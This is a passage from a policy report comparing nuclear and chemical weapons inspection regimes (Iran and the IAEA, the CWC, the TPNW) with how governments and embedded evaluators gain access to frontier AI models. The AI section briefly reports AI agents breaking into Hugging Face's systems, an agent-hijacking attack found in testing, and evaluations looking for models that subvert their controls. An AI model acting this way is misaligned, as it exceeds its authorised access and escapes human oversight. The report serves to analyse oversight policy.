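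Iran agreed to apply the protocol again as part of the 2015 nuclear deal with six major powers, a political agreement in which it limited its programme in return for relief from sanctions. Its government promised to seek ratification of the protocol after eight years. Until then, Iran would apply it provisionally under Article 17(b), which lets a state start before ratification. It began doing so on 16 January 2016. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran's parliament ordered a reduction in inspections in December 2020. Iran stopped applying the protocol on 23 February 2021, as the IAEA (2025) reported to the Board.

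Even while the protocol applied, Iran could delay inspectors. They had had the right to visit undeclared places since 2016, but in 2020 Iran refused for months to let them visit two, until Iran and the IAEA reached an agreement on 26 August. Inspectors then used complementary access to take environmental samples at the first place, according to Crisis Group, an organisation that studies conflicts.

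Iran's record includes several layers of inspection rights, most of which have lapsed or stopped working.

| Source of the rights | When it applied in Iran | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CSA | Since 15 May 1974 | In force, but Iran withholds most access and reports |
| Modified Code 3.1 | 2003 to 2007, and 2016 to 2021 | The IAEA regards it as binding; Iran does not apply it |
| Additional Protocol | December 2003 to February 2006, and January 2016 to February 2021 | Signed but not ratified |
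| Security Council resolutions | 2006 to 2016, and again from September 2025 | Western governments regard them as binding; Iran, Russia and China do not |
| Cairo understanding | From 9 September 2025 | Iran declared it terminated on 20 November 2025 |

In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report of 4 June, the Director General describes Iran's refusal to apply modified Code 3.1 as contrary to its safeguards agreement, but its refusal to apply the Additional Protocol as contrary only to resolutions of the Security Council and the IAEA Board.

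### The attacks of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its CSA because Iran had failed since 2019 to co-operate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. The Board therefore applied the broader reading of the CSA, judging Iran by what it had left out of its declarations, although Iran was no longer applying the protocol.

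Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending co-operation with the agency. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

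The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60% uranium-235. Weapons typically use about 90%, and getting from 60% to 90% takes comparatively little more work. At 60%, the 440.9 kilograms would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a possible weapon. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of that stock. Without the CSA, nobody outside Iran would have known so precisely what material inspectors could no longer monitor.

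### The Cairo understanding

Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed a document in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on how inspections would resume. The two sides did not publish it, but Grossi described it to the Board the next day in a prepared statement (IAEA, 2025). He said the document set out procedures for inspections and notifications at all Iran's declared facilities and provided for Iran to report on the attacked sites and the material in them. Iran would follow its own new internal procedures before inspectors got access. He also said that he had been trying to reconcile the Iranian law with the CSA, and that the document did not change either side's rights or obligations.

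Iran's CSA, its second agreement after the NPT, already gave the IAEA the right to inspect. The Cairo document was in effect a third agreement, on how Iran would honour that right. This made resuming inspections easier to negotiate, but it also gave Iran something new to withdraw from without leaving the CSA or the NPT.

On 28 August Britain, France and Germany had started the procedure that restored the old UN sanctions in late September. Iran then announced that the Cairo document was void. On 12 November the IAEA reported that Iran had taken no steps to implement it, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Inspectors had nevertheless returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not hit, Grossi told the Board on 19 November (IAEA, 2025). The next day the Board asked him for regular detailed reports on the uranium stock and centrifuges. The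 United States supported the request and argued that the restored Council resolutions gave the IAEA additional prohibitions to verify (*U.S. Statement*, 2025). Iran formally terminated the Cairo document the same day.

Early in 2026 the IAEA saw vehicles moving regularly near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to inspect the tunnels and to examine the design of a new enrichment plant, also at Isfahan, whose exact location it did not know. Iran refused both requests. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the IAEA stopped its inspections for the second time.

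### Whether war excuses Iran

On 9 September 2026, Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, based Iran's legal defence on Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). Article 61 lets a party suspend a treaty if the destruction of something indispensable makes performance temporarily impossible, and Article 62 deals with a fundamental change of circumstances. Najafi argued that nobody could give inspectors safe access to plants under attack, and noted that the IAEA itself had withdrawn its staff for safety reasons. He insisted that Iran had not stopped or suspended its obligations but was unable to perform them.

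France, Germany, Britain and the United States replied that the IAEA saw no current technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out and was ready to return at short notice. In their joint statement, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they said that Iran could not suspend the agreement under any circumstances. All four governments were sponsoring the resolution against Iran, and the United States had bombed the sites.

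Iran's defence is reasonable for a bombed tunnel during an air campaign, but it does not cover most of what the IAEA has asked for. The attacks of June 2025 left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities undamaged. In the months before June 2026, inspectors visited only the three at the Bushehr power station, so the other ten went without a visit. Iran has also withheld written reports on its uranium, which need no inspector on site and which the IAEA says the CSA requires "without delay". The IAEA offered to review the design of the new Isfahan plant at the Iranian atomic energy organisation's offices in Tehran.

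The attacks did give Iran a political argument that the legal answer does not address. Two states with nuclear weapons bombed its safeguarded plants, and the IAEA could do nothing to prevent it. In June 2025, Grossi reminded the Board of earlier resolutions by IAEA members that treat armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of international law. A government in Iran's position may well see precise declarations as a list of targets, though Iran had stopped applying both the protocol and modified Code 3.1 four years before the attacks.

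### The route to the Security Council

According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the Board needed a further resolution to report Iran to the Council after finding it non-compliant in June 2025. It passed one on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. In 1993 the Board had reported North Korea on the same day it found a breach. The four Western governments called the report to the Council mandatory under the IAEA's Statute, yet described the fifteen-month wait as patience to give Iran more chances. The Board evidently treated the timing as a choice.

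Under Article 19 of Iran's CSA, the Board need only find that the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, and it made that finding in June 2025. Najafi argued that the Board had no basis for the finding, because the IAEA has never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material. But Article 19 does not require a report of diversion, so the agreement put the burden on Iran to make verification possible.

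The legal finding has not led Iran to grant access. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Council unlikely, because Russia and China can veto it and have condemned the Board's decision. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi told the Council in late October 2026 that access was "Iran's legal obligation".

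In mid-November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Two days later, in a television interview, deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported on 19 November that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. By then they had been unable to check the highly enriched uranium for seventeen months, though the IAEA normally aims to verify such material about once a month.

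War can prevent inspections even when the state is willing to allow them. Ukraine has both a CSA and an Additional Protocol in force, but the IAEA again could not draw the broader conclusion about Ukraine for 2025. The European Union attributed this to conditions outside Ukraine's control that kept inspectors from some of its declared material.

Iran could still end its obligations by leaving the NPT. In November 2026 Ebrahim Azizi, head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, announced that withdrawal bills were already registered and that parliament would quickly pass one if the leadership decided to leave, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. Withdrawal would end the CSA. Iran never ratified the protocol, so the IAEA could not rely on it instead, and its main remaining claim to inspect would rest on Security Council resolutions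 that Russia and China no longer recognise.

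## Chemical weapons and the nuclear ban treaty: one without a second agreement, one with it

Several of the inspection rights that lapsed in Iran came from arrangements that Iran had made separately from the NPT and could drop without leaving the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 29 April 1997, does not need a second agreement before inspectors can arrive, because a government that joins accepts inspection in the same document that bans the weapons. A treaty banning nuclear weapons, drafted twenty years later, again relies on separate agreements with the IAEA.

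### Inspection rights inside the treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) forbids its parties to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they own. It also creates an agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which every party joins automatically. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing dual-use technologies* that governments modelled the OPCW on the IAEA. Unlike IAEA inspectors under the NPT, OPCW inspectors get their rights from the treaty itself, with no second agreement.

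Those rights are in a long Verification Annex, which has the same legal force as the articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Some proposed AI treaties copy parts of the annex's wording. Part II, reproduced in the same site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, settles in advance many practical points that a reluctant government could use to stall. The OPCW sends each party a list of inspectors, and anyone the party does not reject in writing within 30 days counts as accepted. The party may object to an inspector later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days and cannot remove anyone from a team whose visit the OPCW has already announced. Inspectors may bring any equipment on a list the parties have jointly approved.

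At the site, the team has "the right to unimpeded access" and chooses what to examine. It may interview staff in the presence of government representatives, who can object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the question goes to the government in writing.

Any party can also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another party's territory, and the inspected state cannot refuse. George H. W. Bush, then US vice president, proposed this in 1984, which shocked other governments, according to *Still Rudderless* by the arms control analyst Smithson. No party had requested such an inspection by mid-1999.

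### From ratification to the first inspection

Suppose that Norland, the imaginary state that joined the NPT on 4 January 2027, also deposits its instrument of accession to the CWC that day. Its defence laboratory makes a few hundred grams of nerve agent a year to test gas masks. One of its ink factories uses 15 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a solvent that chemists can turn into mustard gas.

The CWC takes effect for Norland 30 days later, on 3 February. Norland then has 30 days, until 5 March, to declare any chemical weapons, any weapons plant it has had since 1946, the laboratory and the factory. By then it must also name points of entry from which inspectors can reach any site within 12 hours, and supply a standing clearance number for OPCW aircraft. If it acknowledges the list of inspectors on 8 February, it must issue their visas by 10 March.

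The OPCW must inspect the laboratory "promptly" after Norland declares it. Suppose it chooses 20 April. It gives 72 hours' notice, and Norland confirms receipt within an hour. Norland must help the team reach the laboratory within 12 hours of landing, and the staff may spend up to three hours briefing the inspectors before work begins. The inspectors are in the building 15 weeks after Norland joined the treaty, compared with 16 months in the earlier NPT example, where Norland also met every deadline.

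Inspectors must first visit the ink factory within a year of the declaration, by March 2028. The rules differ by type of site because the CWC sorts chemicals into three schedules, from the most dangerous, which have few peaceful uses, to those that industry makes in bulk. The limits in this table come from the OPCW's published text.

| Site | Yearly amount that a state must declare | Notice of inspection | Facility agreement |
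|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 laboratory | More than 100 grams made, or any amount made for protective purposes | 72 hours for the first visit, then 24 | Within 180 days |
| Schedule 2 plant | More than 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne made, processed or used, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | Within 90 days of the first inspection, unless both sides agree that it is not needed |
| Schedule 3 plant | More than 30 tonnes made | 120 hours | Only if the state asks |
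| Other organic chemical plants | More than 200 tonnes made, or 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours | Only if the state asks |

Industry again obtained limits on inspections. An inspection may last up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and 24 hours at a plant in the last two rows, unless both sides agree to extend it. Each of these plants may receive at most two routine inspections a year. For the last two rows combined, a country may receive at most three inspections a year plus 5% of the number of sites it declares, up to a maximum of 20.

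Norland cannot delay the first inspection by negotiating slowly, because there is nothing to negotiate before it. It can still avoid routine inspections by not sending its declaration, since those inspections cover only declared sites.

### What facility agreements settle

A facility agreement is a contract between the OPCW and a state on how inspections work at one site. For a Schedule 2 plant, it sets how often inspections happen, how thorough they are and what procedures inspectors follow. For a Schedule 1 laboratory, it also sets how long inspectors may stay, according to the US Code of Federal Regulations (2015). The agreements follow models that all the parties approve together and that must allow for future changes in technology.

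The first inspection comes before the agreement, and one of its purposes is to gather the information the two sides need to write it, according to Part III of the annex on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Plants that destroy chemical weapons are the main exception. If such a plant opens more than a year after the treaty takes effect for the state, the agreement must be complete 180 days before the plant begins work. For plants already running, the OPCW's Executive Council, its governing body of 41 states, may accept transitional arrangements.

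Later inspections can also go ahead without an agreement at most commercial plants. If inspectors at a Schedule 2 plant want to see another part of the site and no facility agreement exists, the managed access rules apply. These rules, written for challenge inspections, let a company protect its secrets during an inspection. Schedule 3 and other plants normally have no agreement. The Convention is less explicit about Schedule 1 laboratories and weapons stores, where an agreement is compulsory, but nothing in it delays access until the agreement is in place. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention accordingly describes the inspectors' right of access as subject to the facility agreement "(if any)".

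The number of facility agreements that were late or never concluded is unclear. Leklem (1998), in *At One Year, CWC Progress Tempered by Limited Transparency*, counts late declarations but does not mention facility agreements. Some agreements were probably late, because inspectors did not finish their first visits to the original parties' weapons sites and Schedule 1 laboratories until mid-February 1998. For any of these sites declared on time in May 1997, the 180-day deadline had passed by late November. Some governments may have declared their sites late, which would have moved the deadline.

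A facility agreement can narrow what inspectors do, much as the IAEA's confidential working rules can. American officials, citing safety, refused to let inspectors weigh the US Army's large containers of chemical agent. According to Smithson, they privately admitted that weighing would have exposed inaccuracies in the American declaration. The American facility agreement allowed inspectors to weigh only boxes of munitions. Indian officials, who had seen that agreement as members of the Executive Council, later resisted weighing too.

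### Late declarations

By the end of April 1998, a year after the CWC took effect, 78 of its 108 parties had sent their declarations, nearly half of them late, according to Leklem. Many were also incomplete, so most parties were in "technical non-compliance", which Smithson calls a euphemism for breaking a binding obligation. Iran, which the United States suspected of holding blister, blood and choking agents, had declared nothing. By March 1999 more than 90 parties had made an initial declaration. Some had still left out industry, since several parties first declared industrial activities from 2002, when OPCW staff began comparing declarations with public trade data, according to the Arms Control Association.

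Some parties still declare late, though on a smaller scale. The OPCW (2025) reports that 88 parties had declared their 2023 activities by the end of 2024, 68 of them by the 30 March deadline. The other 20 were months late at most, whereas decades passed before inspectors could enter Somalia or Guinea under the NPT.

Nobody punished the late states in the first two years. José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, told Leklem there was "a limit to this tolerance", but a year later Smithson found that late states had received little criticism and no formal penalty.

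### Three years before inspectors entered American plants

The United States ratified the CWC five days before it took effect, and in May 1997 sent a declaration that covered its weapons sites but omitted its chemical industry. The treaty text required the full declaration within 30 days of the treaty taking effect, by 29 May, although the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* gives the due date as July 1997.

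The Chemical Weapons Convention bound the American government, which still needed a law before it could compel private companies to report their chemicals and admit foreign inspectors. The Senate passed a bill in May 1997. The House of Representatives passed its version that November, attached to an unrelated measure imposing sanctions on Russian firms that had helped Iran build missiles. The Clinton administration was trying to settle the missile dispute without sanctions, and the bill stalled. Congress passed the law inside a large spending bill, and Clinton signed it on 21 October 1998.

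The agencies then argued over who would be in charge until Clinton settled the matter in June 1999. The US Commerce Department (1999) issued the final rules on 30 December. Companies had until 30 March 2000 to report, and the first inspection of an American commercial plant took place in May 2000, three years after the declaration was due. The chemical industry had not caused the delay. Its main trade association had supported ratification and called the inspection burden reasonable.

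By then the OPCW had conducted more than 300 industry inspections in other countries, some of them at foreign subsidiaries of American companies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, counted 84 American sites open to inspection because they handled the more sensitive chemicals, and expected about 475 more that made less sensitive ones.

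The OPCW moved some of the inspections it had planned for American plants in 1999 to other countries, whose governments resented the extra visits. Smithson reports that Italy, China, France and Germany were among those that threatened to stop inspections on their territory until the United States declared its industry. According to Leklem, the United States also found it hard to press Iran and India about their declarations while its own was incomplete.

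The law that ended the delay also weakened the treaty. It allowed the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, although the United States had proposed the rule against refusals. It barred sending samples abroad for analysis, and two other countries told Bustani that they would copy this ban. It also exempted mixtures containing less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical from declaration, but governments had informally settled on a 30% threshold. The Commerce Department, short of money and staff, planned to host only one OPCW team at a time, with at least a week between visits to industry. It had hosted 35 industry inspections by September 2002, according to Goldman (2002), a department official.

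American obstruction could also be petty. During one early inspection, the team brought the wrong electrical adapter. Their American escorts refused to lend them one or let them buy one in a shop, because it would not have been on the approved equipment list.

The Chemical Weapons Convention included inspection rights, but inspectors still did not get into American plants on time because the treaty depended on a national law. The delay was narrower than the ones under the NPT. It affected only commercial plants, and inspectors made about 60 visits to American sites, many of them military, in the first year. No government could claim that the terms were still being negotiated, as North Korea did for years under the NPT.

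### The nuclear ban treaty returns to two steps

Governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) on 7 July 2017, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021. Unlike the NPT, it bans nuclear weapons for all its parties. No state with nuclear weapons has joined.

Article 3 of the TPNW requires a party without nuclear weapons to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) with the IAEA that follows INFCIRC/153. A party that lacks one must begin talks within 180 days of the TPNW taking effect for it, and bring the agreement into force within eighteen months of that same date. The NPT also allows eighteen months but counts them from the start of talks. Under the TPNW, a state that takes the full 180 days to begin talks has about a year left to finish.

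The TPNW obliges states to keep at least the safeguards they had when it entered into force on 22 January 2021. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a state that had an Additional Protocol in force on that date must keep it or something equivalent, but the treaty does not require other states to accept one.

Article 4 sets a higher standard for states that give up nuclear weapons. Their agreement must give credible assurance that they have no undeclared nuclear material or activities, which in practice means a CSA and an Additional Protocol. A state that disarms before joining has the same 180 days and eighteen months. A state that joins first must begin talks by the time it finishes eliminating its weapons and then has eighteen months. The treaty specifies no safeguards for the period in between, though the state's disarmament plan may include some.

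The treaty's preamble calls the NPT the "cornerstone" of the system for disarming states and preventing the spread of weapons, and using the IAEA's existing agreements fits that view. Using them also took little new work, because nearly every state that might join already had a CSA. Negotiators had only a few weeks in 2017, hardly enough time to write inspection rules as extensive as the CWC's annex. Making the Additional Protocol compulsory would also have reopened a dispute with non-aligned governments, which made up much of the treaty's support and many of which regard the protocol as voluntary.

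The Netherlands cast the only vote against the nuclear ban treaty, citing weak verification and its obligations to NATO. The criticism of verification is fair as far as the Additional Protocol is concerned. The drafters knew in 2017 that INFCIRC/153 alone had failed to expose Iraq's programme, but they required more only from former nuclear-armed states and from states that had already accepted more. Two parties with identical nuclear industries can therefore owe different degrees of openness because one of them signed an Additional Protocol before 2021.

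### How the two designs compare

The CWC brought inspectors in much sooner after taking effect than the NPT did. CWC inspections began in June 1997, within about two months, and after a year inspectors had made more than 200 visits in 25 countries. The first safeguards agreement under the NPT, with Finland, took effect 23 months after the treaty did. Measured from signature, however, the NPT was faster. Finland's agreement was in force three years and seven months after governments signed the NPT in July 1968, while the first CWC inspection came more than four years after the signing in January 1993. Governments had also spent over two decades negotiating the CWC. Its drafters did most of the slow work before the treaty took effect, which spared later members the separate agreement that every late joiner to the NPT still has to conclude.

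The CWC also treats its parties more equally than the NPT does. The United States and Russia, which declared large stocks of chemical weapons, accepted the same inspection rules as a country with no chemical industry. Under the NPT, a state's obligations depend on whether it is a nuclear-weapon state and which protocols it has accepted. National laws and facility agreements make the CWC less uniform in practice, but other parties can still point to a common text.

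Technical rules are easier to change under the CWC. If the Executive Council recommends a technical or administrative change to the annexes and no party objects within 90 days, the change binds every party 180 days after the OPCW confirms its approval. If a party objects, all the parties decide together. In 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1, which took effect for every party in June 2020. By contrast, the IAEA had to ask each state separately to accept the stricter small quantities protocol, and some had not done so twenty years later.

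A larger change to the CWC, such as much wider access for inspectors, needs a formal amendment, which any state party can block by voting against it. With separate agreements, states can accept stronger inspections even if others refuse, and most have done so through the Additional Protocol.

The CWC's parties had to build and pay for their own inspectorate, which a treaty that uses the IAEA does not need. They also required the OPCW to negotiate a small agreement for each Schedule 1 laboratory, each weapons site and most Schedule 2 plants. The IAEA similarly agrees working rules for each nuclear facility, but it has also had to negotiate an agreement with nearly every state.

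### Creating an agency and borrowing one

One explanation for the difference between the CWC and the NPT is that the CWC created its own agency, the OPCW, while the NPT relies on an existing one, the IAEA. The CWC's parties are all members of the OPCW and could give it powers directly. The IAEA is a separate organisation with its own members, so the NPT's drafters could not order it to inspect 180 countries without its agreement.

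This explains why a treaty that relies on an existing agency needs that agency's consent, but not why the agency needs a separate agreement with each state. The IAEA's Statute allows it to apply safeguards at the request of the parties to a multilateral arrangement. Governments could have written the inspection rules into the NPT and asked the IAEA Board to accept the task in one decision. IAEA inspectors also worked in Iraq from 1991 under a Security Council resolution, without a negotiated agreement on their powers.

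The dispute over who would inspect Western Europe explains more of the difference. Until governments settled it, they could not have put complete rules in the NPT, whether for the IAEA or for a new agency.

The TPNW's use of an existing agency, the IAEA, helps explain why it relies on a second agreement. By 2017 the IAEA had safeguards agreements with almost every state, and a new agency would have duplicated them. Even so, the drafters could have written the Additional Protocol's rules into the treaty as a minimum for every party and asked the IAEA to apply them.

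A treaty that creates its own agency can still need separate agreements. Under the CWC, the OPCW signs bilateral agreements with individual governments to define its general legal privileges, such as the immunity of its property. Inspections don't have to wait for these agreements, because the treaty's Verification Annex grants the immunities that inspectors need on a mission, and these apply from the start.

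The TPNW's parties must designate an "international authority" to negotiate and verify the elimination of a nuclear arsenal if a nuclear-armed state joins. They could ask the IAEA, which would have to consent and might want its own agreement with the disarming state, or create a new body. In either case, under the treaty, the authority would negotiate the disarmament plan with the state concerned, so inspectors would again have to wait for terms that nobody has yet written.

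## How governments get access to AI models today

No treaty gives a government or an international body the right to test another country's AI models. Governments that examine frontier models, the most capable current systems, before release mostly rely on the developers' consent. The main exception is the European Union, whose law has let the European Commission demand access since August 2026.

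States sign nuclear safeguards agreements under a treaty. Agreements on access to AI models are not based on a treaty, and the party granting access is usually a company. The company has no obligation to sign and no deadline for doing so.

### What Britain and the United States have signed

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. AISI is part of a government department, so in December 2025 the minister for science and technology signed a memorandum on its behalf with Google, which owns Google DeepMind. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* gives AISI "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models for 36 months, but its general terms make it "voluntary, not legally binding". AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate memorandum on joint research, such as ways to monitor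 the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Trump told agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence". It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

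According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the centre test models before and after release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can measure what a model can do and not just what it refuses to do. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. The centre concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons.

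In 2025 the centre tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. That September, OpenAI reported that the testers had found two security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could have controlled the computer it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Access clearly did some good, but the public knows about it because OpenAI chose to publish an account of the test. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests of this kind.

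Some testing needs no agreement. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The US centre then assessed it, according to a news item on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. An international evaluator could do the same without a treaty, but downloading a model does not show how the developer trained it or what the developer has not released.

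### What stays secret, and who can refuse

Governments accepted the standard nuclear safeguards text partly because they could see that their competitors had the same terms. AI developers cannot see their competitors' terms. NIST announced its agreements without publishing them. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date companies would start using it. CBS News later found that the text was still not public (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

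According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the US centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head. Two former officials told the AP that staff now report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

A developer may refuse to give either government access to its models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and depends on their goodwill. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in British regulation. The US centre's mandate is to "establish voluntary agreements" with developers. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies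 by foreign governments", so it would be an awkward partner for an international evaluator.

### September 2026: when the company's consent was not enough

AISI's arrangements ran into trouble, though not because a developer had breached them. In September 2026 AISI published a letter citing Anthropic's statement that it had given its Mythos 5.1 model only to American organisations. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the letter, along with reports, based on anonymous officials, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

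On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said Britain had worked for weeks with the US government and the laboratories to keep its access. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story syndicated by NDTV Profit, says this reversed an American policy that had required White House approval first. When a reporter asked whether the access would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

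AISI's agreements are with companies, so if the US government intervened, it broke no promise to Britain. It also has other ways to control the developers. Bloomberg reports that earlier in 2026 the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. An outside evaluator with a valid contract can therefore still lose access if the developer's home government objects. In nuclear inspections, by contrast, the government itself makes the commitment and has to make plant operators comply.

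### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the details came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised on 12 September to do the same, with "employee-like access", but neither pledge involved a government.

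In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than a hundred researchers and organisation leaders set out what would make embedding evaluators in AI companies credible. They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, that AI companies neither own nor govern them, and that no payment depend on the findings. They also wanted several evaluators at each company, free to say where they disagreed with each other or with the company's staff.

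The forum's letter appeared on 18 September, the same day Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators. The letter says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine. A consultancy that earns money from the spread of AI will have a harder time proving its independence than a charity will.

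The companies and the evaluators argued mainly over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. Industrial states had the same fear about nuclear inspectors and negotiated one set of limits for everyone, whereas each AI company has been negotiating its own limits.

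Anthropic gave the fullest access to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk staff. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR is the only evaluator on the highest of three access levels.

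OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November. Their access varies with the task and can include source code, training data, unfinished models and conversations with staff, according to the company's description quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Much of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Publication |
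|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No prior approval; redactions in fixed categories |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Narrow reviews of biological risk | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, looking for models that try to subvert their own or their successors' controls | Public reports, which may explain the limits of the work |
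| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests | Findings for the company and the public |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by reward | Public reporting planned |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysing models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo Research secured the right to describe the limits of its own work, and its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this essential to the pilot. Without that right, outsiders cannot tell whether evaluators who report no problems had enough access to find them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions under which its staff will work.

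Critics say that OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the choice of evaluators credible but concluded that the scheme did not meet Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI presented the scheme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the promise.

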